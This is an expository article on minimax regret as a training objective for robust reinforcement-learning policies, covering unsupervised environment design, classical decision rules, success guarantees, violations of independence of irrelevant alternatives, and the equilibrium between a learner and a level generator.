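# Minimax regret as a training objective for robust policies: how it works and what it guarantees

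## Training a policy when the distribution of tasks is unknown

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the probabilities of future circumstances are unknown. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option for the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule comes from the statistics of the early 1950s. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have also used it as a training objective. They train a program on simulated tasks to reduce its largest regret, while a second program searches for tasks on which the first program's regret is large. Automatically choosing training tasks in response to the program being trained is called unsupervised environment design (UED).

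*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which coined the term "unsupervised environment design", gives the example of a robot that must learn in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can be arranged in a great many ways, and some may be stacked. The designer can simulate any arrangement but does not know which ones are typical of the warehouse. Most of the paper's experiments use a simpler environment, a square room of 13 by 13 tiles with a starting point, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The positions of all these items are unknown. In another experiment, with a simulated hopping robot, the unknowns at test time are mass and friction. The simulator will run whatever settings it receives, so a person or a program has to choose them.

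### Levels, policies and partial observability

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A policy is the rule that uses the program's observations so far to choose its next action, or to assign probabilities to the possible actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced more by a discount factor γ. In the maze used by Dennis and colleagues, the program receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·(M/T) if it reaches the goal at step M, where T is the maximum number of steps, and 0 if it never reaches the goal.

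A level is one fully specified task, such as a maze with a particular set of walls and a particular goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) credits this usage to research on procedurally generated games. The term has since been used more widely, and in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) a level may be the layout of a laser-tag arena or a racing track. The level space Θ contains every level that the simulator can produce, and a level distribution Λ assigns probabilities to them. The policy being trained is the learner, and whatever chooses its levels is the generator.

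The maze learner sees only a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction it faces, and it must move to see the rest of the maze. The task is partially observable, meaning that each observation leaves out part of the true state. As a result, a good policy needs memory, and two levels with different best routes can look identical for many steps.

The standard formal model for a single such task is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Dennis and colleagues add a slot for the free parameters and obtain the underspecified version, the UPOMDP. It consists of the possible states, observations and actions, the set Θ of possible parameter settings θ, the discount factor γ and three functions. The transition function gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state, the action and the parameters. The observation function turns a state into an observation, and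 the reward function assigns the reward. Fixing θ leaves an ordinary POMDP, so *COvolve* (2026) describes a UPOMDP as a set of POMDPs.

Definitions differ in when the parameters θ can change and what they control. Dennis and colleagues let them change at every time step, which suits a robot pushed around by random forces. *TRACED* (2025) fixes θ for the whole episode and uses it to set the starting state and the transitions, but keeps the same reward function on all levels. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward may also vary with θ. Below, θ is fixed within each episode unless otherwise stated.

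### Regret on a level

Write U_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, and Π for the set of policies under consideration. The regret of π on θ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \;=\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} U_\theta(\pi') \;-\; U_\theta(\pi)$$

or, in the wording of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the shortfall from an optimal policy for that level. It is never negative for a policy in Π, and it is zero exactly when no policy in Π does better on θ. The comparison policy π′ can be a different one on every level. In a maze it may be a policy that happens to turn the right way at each junction of that particular maze, including junctions where nothing in view favours one turn over the other.

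The word "regret" misleads in two ways. The statistician Leonard Savage found it too "charged with emotion" and called the quantity "loss" instead in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). He also worried that readers would suppose the person always finds out how large the shortfall was. A maze learner usually does not, because an episode ends without revealing the length of the shortest route.

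The other source of confusion is the theory of bandits, which studies a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Regret there is normally cumulative. It adds up the gap in each round between the payout of the best single machine and that of the machine the gambler played, so it measures how much the gambler lost while learning. Regret on a level is defined for one policy on one task and doesn't include mistakes made during training. The two notions have a common origin, since Dennis and colleagues trace the bandit literature back to Savage's rule through later work on sequential decisions.

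### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

In decision theory, a decision under ignorance is one where the chooser can list the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them. For a designer training in a simulator, the options are policies and the states are levels. Three old rules for making decisions under ignorance correspond to three ways of training a policy.

The principle of insufficient reason, which tradition attributes to Laplace, treats all states as equally likely and takes the option with the highest average. Maximin, after Abraham Wald, takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret takes the option whose largest regret is smallest:

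$$\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

An example from Puppe and Schlag (2006), *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, shows how maximin and minimax regret can differ. The first option yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while the second option yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option because its minimum is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret depends on the sizes of the differences between the options within each state, and it selects the first option because its largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second. If the second option yielded 19.5 instead of 10, its largest regret would fall to 0.5 and both rules would select it.

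Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) considers a statistician who must choose a procedure for gathering data and drawing a conclusion without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. Wald scored a procedure by its risk, which is the expected loss from wrong conclusions plus the expected cost of the observations. When prior probabilities do not exist or the statistician does not know them, he thought it generally reasonable to choose the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. He also treated the problem as a zero-sum game against Nature, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, though he conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the risk. In environment design, the opponent can be an actual program that generates levels and whose training pushes it towards ones that are bad for the learner.

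Wald assigned zero loss to a correct decision, so according to Savage, minimax loss and minimax regret are the same rule in the problems Wald regarded as typical. Savage had thought the regret version was Wald's until Wald told him that it was Savage's invention.

Maximin utility and minimax regret can lead to different choices when the best achievable outcome differs from state to state, and Savage thought maximin untenable. His example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a utility of −1 whether or not it is sound, while using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The maximin choice is to discard it. If a free test is available that errs one time in ten, obeying the test yields −1.9 on average when the ladder is defective. This is worse than −1, so the maximin choice is still to discard the ladder, as it would be for any test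 with even a slight chance of passing a defective one. Discarding the ladder untested has a regret of 2 if it is sound, while obeying the test has an expected regret of at most 0.9, so minimax regret ranks obeying the test higher. Because maximin can ignore good evidence, it is a poor objective for a learner whose competence lies entirely in acting on what it observes.

Systematic comparison of such rules began with Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation research memorandum on the axioms behind each criterion; a published version followed in 1954. In Puppe and Schlag's restatement, maximin's ranking of two options stays the same when other options are added. Minimax regret is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if there is no state in which the new option is strictly better than every existing one, because regret is measured against the best available option in each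 state. Listing the same state twice changes the ranking under neither rule.

An equal-weights average fails that last test, which matters in practice for simulators. In the maze of Dennis and colleagues, the parameters are a sequence of wall placements, and placing a wall on an occupied tile does nothing. A layout with fifty separate walls can arise from 50! different sequences, while a layout with a single wall can arise from far fewer. Sampling the parameters uniformly therefore makes some layouts much more likely than others, which the designer may not have intended.

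Dennis and colleagues applied these rules to training by expressing each as a function Λ that maps the current policy π to a distribution over levels, Λ(π).

| Decision rule | Policy it favours | Training method | Levels for the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | highest average return | domain randomisation | uniform draws, whatever the policy |
| Maximin | highest minimum return | adversary that lowers return | the level with the lowest return |
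| Minimax regret | lowest maximum regret | adversary that raises regret | levels with high regret |

The last row describes how training proceeds. To represent minimax regret exactly, Dennis and colleagues need a more elaborate mixture of the highest-regret level and a baseline distribution. Their practical method, PAIRED, approximates regret by comparing the learner's performance with that of a second learner on the same level.

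They also proved that the correspondence extends beyond these three rules. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return across all levels exceeds the other's best. For deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP, a ranking of policies can take the form "higher expected return under Λ(π) is better", for some recipe Λ, exactly when it respects total domination and treats policies with equal, certain outcomes as equal. These conditions are so weak that almost every rule for decisions under ignorance fits the framework, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

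### One maze, three generators

In the maze, a learner can have an excellent average return over random levels without ever having had to find its way round a long wall. Suppose domain randomisation fills 50 of the room's 169 tiles with wall, chosen at random. A straight wall across the room with one gap takes 12 particular tiles, and the chance that all 12 are filled is about one in six million. Counting all 13 rows, all 13 columns and every position of the gap, fewer than one level in 18,000 contains such a wall. A labyrinth needs many of them at once. A learner that failed on every level with such a wall would lose less than 1/18,000 in average return, which is far too little for training to correct.

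An adversary that lowers return has the opposite problem, because it can choose levels that no policy can solve. *COvolve* describes it as placing all probability on the single level where the current policy does worst. In a maze, that level is easy to build by putting the goal in a corner and walling off the two adjacent tiles. The return is then zero, the lowest possible, whatever the learner does, so it can learn nothing from the level. The maximin decision rule fails too. Once Θ contains a single sealed maze, every policy has a minimum return of zero, so maximin ranks skilled and useless policies equally.

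The same thing happened outside mazes, with the hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it over 300 training iterations. After that point, the adversary trained to lower the robot's return could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

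Using regret as the objective removes the incentive to generate levels where the goal is sealed off. For example, a half-trained learner might face three levels, with a limit of 250 steps per episode and no discounting. In a nearly empty room, the shortest route takes 10 steps and the learner takes 20. In a labyrinth, the shortest route takes 60 steps, and the learner reaches the goal in one attempt out of four, taking 100 steps when it succeeds. In the third level, the goal is sealed off.

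| Level | Best return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty room | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.036 |
| Labyrinth | 0.784 | 0.160 | 0.624 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that tries to lower the learner's return picks the maze with the sealed goal, while one that tries to raise regret picks the labyrinth, where the learner is weak but success is possible. The sealed maze has zero regret because even the best policy fails there, so its return is the same as the learner's. Savage had noticed the same effect in a coin-guessing game where the player pays a tax or receives a bonus that doesn't depend on the guess. The payment changes the player's income but not the regret, since it is the same for every guess.

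### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee of small worst-case regret is hard to interpret without knowing which levels it covers, which policies the learner is compared with, and what training must achieve. The maximum is taken over Θ, so the guarantee doesn't cover a floor more slippery than any the simulator can produce. On each level, the learner is compared with the best policy in Π. This standard may be low if the learner's network can represent only weak policies, or impossible to meet if each level has its own ideal policy and the learner cannot tell the levels apart. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the usual result: the learner can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain requirements and if learner and generator reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. Whether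 training reaches that equilibrium depends on the algorithms and computing time, but the requirements on the rewards are part of the decision rule itself, and a designer can check them before training starts.

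## What the minimax regret rule guarantees and what it ignores

Suppose a designer could find the minimax regret policy exactly, with no training error. Let V, the minimax value, be its largest regret over all levels. No level gives more regret than V, so on every level θ

$$U_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} U_\theta(\pi') \;-\; V$$

The bound applies to each level separately, so it still holds if some levels are far more common in deployment than expected. Its usefulness depends on V. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and V is 0.05, the policy's return is within 0.05 of the best possible on every level. If V is 1, the bound implies only that returns are not negative, which is true of every policy. V is 1, for example, when a robot that cannot randomise has one attempt to choose between two identical doors, and only one has a reward of 1 behind it. More training does not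 lower V, which depends only on the level space and the set of policies. Adding levels to Θ can raise V but never lower it.

A similar bound holds when regret is estimated from data. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, considered a predictor trained on n examples from one distribution and tested on another from a known family. They assumed no test distribution makes any example more than B times as frequent as it was in training. With high probability, the predictor with the smallest estimated maximum regret then has a true regret of at most V plus an error proportional to B/√n.

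The rule ignores all regret below the maximum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes that policies tied for the smallest maximum regret may perform very differently on common levels, and the rule cannot choose between them. Very few levels often determine the choice. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) studied public planning, such as for power networks, and showed that if a decision consists of n adjustable numbers, at most n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the minimax regret choice. Their proof assumes a convex set of decisions, unique solutions, and a regret function with no separate valleys in each scenario, so it doesn't extend to neural networks in general. Under these assumptions, if a designer tunes a single controller setting on a thousand simulated levels, two of those levels are enough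 to give the same answer.

### When the rule guarantees success

A small shortfall in return does not by itself mean that a robot reaches its goal. Dennis and colleagues proved that it does under three assumptions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every failure is below every success.
- The gap between the classes, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread within either class.
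- Some policy π* succeeds on every level where any policy can.

Under these assumptions, every minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares a minimax regret policy π with π*. On a solvable level, π* and the best policy both succeed, so their returns differ by at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level both fail, and their returns differ by at most F_max − F_min. Both spreads are smaller than C, so the largest regret of π* is below C. The largest regret of π is no greater than that of π*, so it is below C too. Now suppose that π fails on a solvable level θ. The best return there is at least S_min and the return of π is at most F_max, so

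$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \;\ge\; S_{\min} - F_{\max} \;=\; C$$

which is a contradiction. The printed proof has Regret(π*, θ) > C at this step. This is a slip, since π* succeeds on θ and π is the policy that supposedly fails there. The theorem is unaffected.

Dennis and colleagues give two payoff tables in which other rules miss an available success. In both, successes score from 75 to 100 and failures score from −1 to 0. The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is therefore 75, while the spread is 25 among successes and 1 among failures.

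| Policy | Score on θ₁ | Score on θ₂ | Regret on θ₁ | Regret on θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π_B | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

No policy can succeed on θ₂. Maximin still selects π_A, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1, and so gives up success on θ₁ to score one point higher on θ₂. Minimax regret selects π_B, whose largest regret is 1.

The other table is a problem for averaging.

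| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| π_B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| π_F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Only π_A succeeds on every level, but it has the lowest average score. No weighting of the levels gives it the highest expected score, because the expected scores of the other five policies always have a mean of 80, so at least one of them scores 80 or more. Minimax regret selects π_A, as does maximin in this case.

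### The maze reward breaks the gap condition

The maze that Dennis and colleagues used in their experiments does not meet the conditions of their theorem. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9·(M/T), which ranges from nearly 1 down to 0.1, and the reward for failure is 0. The gap between the lowest reward for success and the reward for failure is therefore 0.1, while the rewards for success vary by almost 0.9.

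Minimax regret can select a policy that fails on a solvable level. In an example with only two policies, a limit of 250 steps and no discounting, a hasty policy reaches the goal of a short level in 10 steps and a careful one in 100, for returns of 0.964 and 0.64. On a long level, the careful policy reaches the goal in 240 steps for a return of 0.136, while the hasty one never reaches it and gets 0. The careful policy's largest regret is 0.324, on the short level, and the hasty policy's is 0.136, on the long level. Minimax regret therefore selects the hasty policy, even though the careful one reaches the goal on both levels.

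Changing 0.9 to 0.4 in the reward fixes this. Every success is then worth at least 0.6, and successes differ by less than 0.4. In the example, the careful policy's largest regret falls to 0.144 and the hasty policy's rises to 0.616. But discounting can undo the fix. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Dennis and colleagues used in training, even a flat reward of 1 is worth only about 0.29 after 250 steps, so the difference between a fast and a slow success can again exceed the difference between a slow success and a failure.

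### Randomised policies can fail

The proof assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a level. But reinforcement learning usually produces policies that assign probabilities to actions, and results about equilibria between learner and generator also generally rely on randomisation. If randomised policies are allowed, the guarantee no longer holds as stated.

In the five-level table, consider a policy that picks one of π_B to π_F uniformly at random at the start of each episode. On every level it scores 100 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 80. Its regret is therefore 20 on every level, compared with 25 for π_A. No other mixture does better, because shifting probability towards π_A lowers the average, and giving the other five policies unequal probabilities lowers the score on at least one level. Minimax regret therefore selects a policy that fails in a fifth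 of all episodes over π_A, which always succeeds.

A weaker guarantee survives. Suppose that levels have no randomness of their own and that the selected policy fails with probability q on a solvable level. Its successful episodes score at most the best return there, and its failed ones score at least C less. Its regret is then at least qC, and since regret cannot exceed V,

$$q \;\le\; \frac{V}{C}$$

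For the values in the table, this gives 20/75, or about 27%, while the actual failure rate is 20%. If rewards are pass-or-fail, with one value for every success and another for every failure, π* has zero regret on every level, so V is zero and the selected policy never fails on a solvable level. The theorem therefore still holds for randomised policies when rewards take this form.

The rule's guarantees don't protect the policy against chance in the level itself. Suppose a shortcut over a slippery floor scores 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while a detour always scores 75. The shortcut has the higher expected return, 80, so the rule selects a policy that always takes it.

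Minimax regret rules often randomise. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) analyses choices between treatments whose effects the data cannot fully determine. In a general class of such problems, when the data leave enough uncertainty, there are infinitely many minimax regret rules, and all of them sometimes randomise. The paper identifies the one that randomises least often, which would suit a designer who wants predictable behaviour.

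### Options that nobody chooses

Decision theorists often require that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. Minimax regret violates this requirement, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down the stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check, at a loss of 4,999 units of utility. The last three columns below show each option's largest regret, first for the original three options and then with a fourth added. The pairs in the headings are the fourth option's payoffs with one and with ten broken cupcakes.

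| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Original options | Adding (20,000, −20,000) | Adding (−10,000, 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** | 20,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | **10,000** |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | **4,999** | 14,999 | 14,999 |
| Added option | | | | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With three options, the robot checks. When Halpern and Leung added an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the rule chose continuing instead. The last column uses a method from Anderson and Zachary, who proved that adding one suitable option can make the rule choose any existing option that is strictly best in some state. The added option is extremely good in that state and as bad as possible in every other. Every existing option then has a large regret in that state, and the one that was already best there has the least.

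Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary note. Suppose policies A, B and C score (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) on three levels. When only two policies are compared at a time, minimax regret ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. A designer who compares saved versions of a policy this way could end up with any of the three, depending on the order of the comparisons.

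In machine learning, the unwanted option may be an overfitted predictor. Agarwal and Zhang describe three predictors whose losses on two distributions are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + ε, 0.4), where ε is small and positive. Minimax regret selects the second predictor, although the third is barely worse on the first distribution and much better on the second distribution. It does so because the first predictor lowers the best loss on the first distribution from 0.5 to 0. Without that predictor, the rule would select the third.

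People can also exploit the effect. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary give an invented example with three projects, in which the rule selects only Y when Z is on offer, but selects both X and Y when Z is not. The company behind Y could therefore keep X out by proposing Z, even though Z would not be built.

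### How serious the objection is

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that Chernoff defended IIA only by appealing to his own sense of what is reasonable, and that what matters is whether violating it leads to worse outcomes. A unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that one cannot judge such axioms without considering the context of the choice.

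The rule is also immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers become keener on a product when a clearly inferior version appears beside it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding a dominated option cannot affect a minimax regret choice, since it leaves the regret of every existing option unchanged.

Puppe and Schlag, extending Milnor's approach, start from conditions that maximin and minimax regret share, such as a complete and transitive ranking within each set of options and a preference for whatever is better in every state. Adding IIA and a limited independence condition leaves only maximin. Weakening IIA to cover only new options that are nowhere strictly best, and strengthening independence, leaves only minimax regret. The stronger independence condition requires the ranking to stay the same when every option is mixed with the same background risk, even if the payoff from that risk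 varies by state. A designer who accepts the shared conditions and insists on full IIA therefore has to give up this stronger condition.

Minimax regret also ignores payoffs that the choice cannot affect, like the tax or bonus in Savage's coin-guessing game. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this property "bonus invariance", and maximin lacks it. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner deciding how much electricity capacity Britain needs. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever the planner does. That cost cancels out of the regret, but it can still decide the choice under a rule that minimises the largest total cost.

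Unavoidable noise cancels out of the regret in the same way. In an example from Agarwal and Zhang, a predictor must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of the mean of a quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The quantity is either always 0.1 or decided by a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, because it does slightly better on the coin flips, where even a perfect estimate has a loss of 0.25. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

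*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) endorses the arguments for rejecting minimax regret and cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. Under some regularity assumptions, their axioms allow only rules that depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Such a rule would work poorly for training on mazes. As with maximin, a single sealed maze makes all the worst returns equal, and one trivially easy maze makes nearly all the best returns equal, so the rule could hardly distinguish a good policy from a poor one.

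Replacing the maximum with another function of the regrets would not restore IIA either. Anderson and Zachary proved that, with at least three options, any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets that satisfies IIA amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Expected regret satisfies IIA because the average of the best achievable scores across states is the same for every option, so it does not affect their ranking. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of IIA as evidence that a person perceives ambiguity rather than having one definite set of probabilities. A designer who has no level distribution and uses regret must therefore accept some dependence on which options are available.

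In environment design, the objection matters less if Π is fixed in advance, since there is then only one set of options, and more if the benchmark comes from whichever policies happen to be available. For example, a larger network may be able to represent a policy that does very well on one unusual level and is useless elsewhere. Training will not select that policy, but its score raises the regret of every other policy on that level.

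### The scale of the rewards

Adding a constant to the returns on one level doesn't change which policy the rule selects, but multiplying them by a constant can. Suppose policy P scores 0.8 on a maze and 0.5 on a racing track, while policy Q scores 0.5 and 0.7. If these are the only two policies, their largest regrets are 0.2 for P and 0.3 for Q, so the rule selects P. If the designer multiplies the track's rewards by 10, the best policy on each level stays the same, but P's regret on the track rises to 2 and the rule selects Q.

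Such differences in scale easily arise by accident. If a simulator gives a reward at every step, a level that lasts ten times as long can have ten times the regret for the same shortfall per step. The maze reward has the opposite effect, since failing on a long level produces little regret when even success there earns only a small reward.

Dividing regret by the best return on each level gives a great deal of weight to levels with almost nothing to gain. Failing completely on a level whose best return is 0.01 would count as much as failing completely on one whose best return is 1. Agarwal and Zhang propose instead dividing each distribution's regret by a measure of how hard it is to estimate from the training data. This gives tighter guarantees for test distributions that resemble the training data, but doesn't account for how much a failure would matter to the user.

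The axioms do not determine how payoffs in different states should be scaled against each other. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in a boom exceeds every payoff in a recession, a rule that ignores one of the two states also satisfies the axioms. A designer who sets the rewards in effect decides how bad a failure on one level is compared with a failure on another, and minimax regret takes that decision as given.

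### Why almost any ranking fits the framework

Dennis and colleagues prove the theorem linking environment design to decisions under ignorance by choosing a distribution over levels, Λ(π), separately for each policy π. This choice can give the policy any expected return between its lowest and its highest. They go through the policies from the lowest-ranked upwards and choose each distribution so that the expected returns rise in the required order. The only rankings they cannot produce this way are those that place a policy below one it totally dominates, meaning one whose best return is lower than the policy's own worst.

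The theorem needs a small correction for cases where one policy's best return equals another's worst. Suppose one policy always scores 5 and another scores 5 or 10. Ranking the first strictly higher satisfies both printed conditions, because neither policy totally dominates the other and only one has a certain outcome. But the second policy's expected return is at least 5 under every distribution. It is enough to add that a policy may not rank strictly above another whose worst return is at least as high as the first policy's best.

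Even with this correction, the theorem permits rankings that place a policy above one that scores higher on every level. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 3 on two levels, while another scores 2 and 4 on the same levels. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect this kind of dominance. Yet a level distribution can represent the reverse ranking if the first policy is evaluated only on the level where it scores 3 and the second only on the level where it scores 2.

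The same example shows that a generator can represent a ranking without training the learner towards the top of it. A learner that starts with the weaker policy would train on the level where it scores 3. If it learned the stronger policy, its score there would rise to 4, but the generator would then switch to the other level, where the new policy scores 2. The learner would have improved on every level but moved down the ranking.

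## The game between a learner and a task generator

For minimax regret, a game between the learner and the generator connects the choice of levels to the policy that the rule selects. The learner picks a policy π, the generator picks a level distribution Λ, and neither sees the other's choice first. The payoff is the expected regret

$$G(\pi,\Lambda) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

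which the generator tries to raise and the learner tries to lower. A pair (π\*, Λ\*) is a Nash equilibrium of this zero-sum game if, for every policy π and every distribution Λ,

$$G(\pi^*,\Lambda) \;\le\; G(\pi^*,\Lambda^*) \;\le\; G(\pi,\Lambda^*)$$

The left inequality means that no distribution gives π\* more regret than Λ\* does, and the right one means that no policy has less regret on Λ\* than π\* does.

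### From an equilibrium to a bound

If the policy is fixed before the generator chooses levels, the generator gains nothing by randomising. Expected regret under Λ is an average of the regrets on single levels, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and always choosing the level with the largest regret achieves that maximum. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove this as a lemma in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The maximum of G(π, Λ) over distributions therefore equals the maximum of Regret(π, θ) over levels.

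Now take any policy π and compare it with the equilibrium policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \;\ge\; G(\pi,\Lambda^*) \;\ge\; G(\pi^*,\Lambda^*) \;=\; \max_{\theta}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^*,\theta)$$

The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average, the second follows from the right half of the equilibrium condition, and the last holds because Λ\* is a best response to π\*. Therefore, no policy has a smaller worst-case regret than π\*, and the payoff at equilibrium is the minimax value V.

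Dennis and colleagues proved this for PAIRED, treating the generator and the antagonist, a second learner, as a single player. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists but is not needed for the chain above. The chain holds only if the generator maximises true regret and finds the worst level in all of Θ. A generator that edits one wall at a time may reach a maze that no single edit makes worse for the learner, even though a much worse maze exists.

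At equilibrium, the generator also uses only levels where regret is exactly V (if Θ is finite), and regret is at most V on the rest. If Λ\* gave some probability to a level with regret below V, the generator could raise its payoff by moving that probability to a level with higher regret. When V is positive, the generator has to mix levels, because the learner could answer any single level with the best policy for it and have no regret. When V is zero, π\* has no regret on any level, so every distribution forms an equilibrium with it, even one with only sealed mazes.

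### A game with two doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two identical doors and can open one. On level θ₁, a reward of 1 lies behind the left door. On level θ₂, a reward of 0.5 lies behind the right door. The robot cannot tell which level it is on.

| Policy | Return on θ₁ | Return on θ₂ | Regret on θ₁ | Regret on θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the left door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: open the right door | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

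Without randomising, the robot does best with A, whose largest regret is 0.5. If it plays A with probability p, its regret is 1 − p on θ₁ and p/2 on θ₂. Raising p lowers the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where both regrets are 1/3.

The same reasoning gives the generator's best strategy. If it chooses θ₁ with probability q, policy A has an expected regret of (1 − q)/2 and policy B has an expected regret of q. The robot would pick the policy with the smaller regret, so the generator does best by making the two equal, at q = 1/3. Both regrets are again 1/3, which is the value of the game. The generator uses the level with the smaller reward twice as often because the robot leans towards the left door.

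Maximin would reverse the robot's preference, so that it opens the left door one time in three. This policy gives an expected return of 1/3 on both levels, the highest minimum available, but its regret on θ₁ is 2/3, twice the minimax regret.

### When an equilibrium exists

The player who moves second in such a game is never worse off for having seen the other's choice, so

$$\max_{\Lambda}\min_{\pi} G(\pi,\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi,\Lambda)$$

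On the left, the environment moves first. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) interprets the worst case over distributions this way. On the right, the learner moves first, and the result is V. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the minimax theorem as the central result on two-player zero-sum games. The theorem makes the two sides equal, so the order of moves does not matter and the game has a definite value.

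The classical form of the theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many options and can randomise over them. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning fits this form if there are finitely many levels, states and actions, the reward function is known, and every episode has the same fixed length. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, where a policy maps each history of observations to an action. The learner can draw one at random at the start of each episode. Expected regret is linear in the probabilities of this draw and in the generator's probabilities, so the theorem applies.

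A policy that randomises at every step can imitate any such draw if it remembers its history. Suppose a robot passes two junctions that look the same, and the draw is between "always left" and "always right". A robot without memory that tosses a coin at each junction will go left and then right a quarter of the time, which neither option allows. The set of memoryless policies therefore lacks some of the mixtures that the theorem requires.

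Continuous parameters such as mass or friction make Θ infinite. Versions of the minimax theorem exist for compact convex sets, with payoffs that are continuous, convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, replaced an infinite set with a grid. In their problem, a policymaker chooses a medical or social treatment after seeing trial data, and nature chooses each treatment's true success rate. They proved that as the grid becomes finer, the minimax regret on the grid approaches the minimax regret on the full set, and that rules nearly optimal on the grid have a worst-case regret over the full set that approaches the same value.

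Their proof requires regret to change continuously with the state, with a single bound on the rate of change for all rules. This condition can fail in a simulator. If for every grid of friction values, however fine, some policy makes the robot fall only between the grid points, then a policy that looks optimal on the grid may perform poorly between those points.

### Best responses cycle, averages settle

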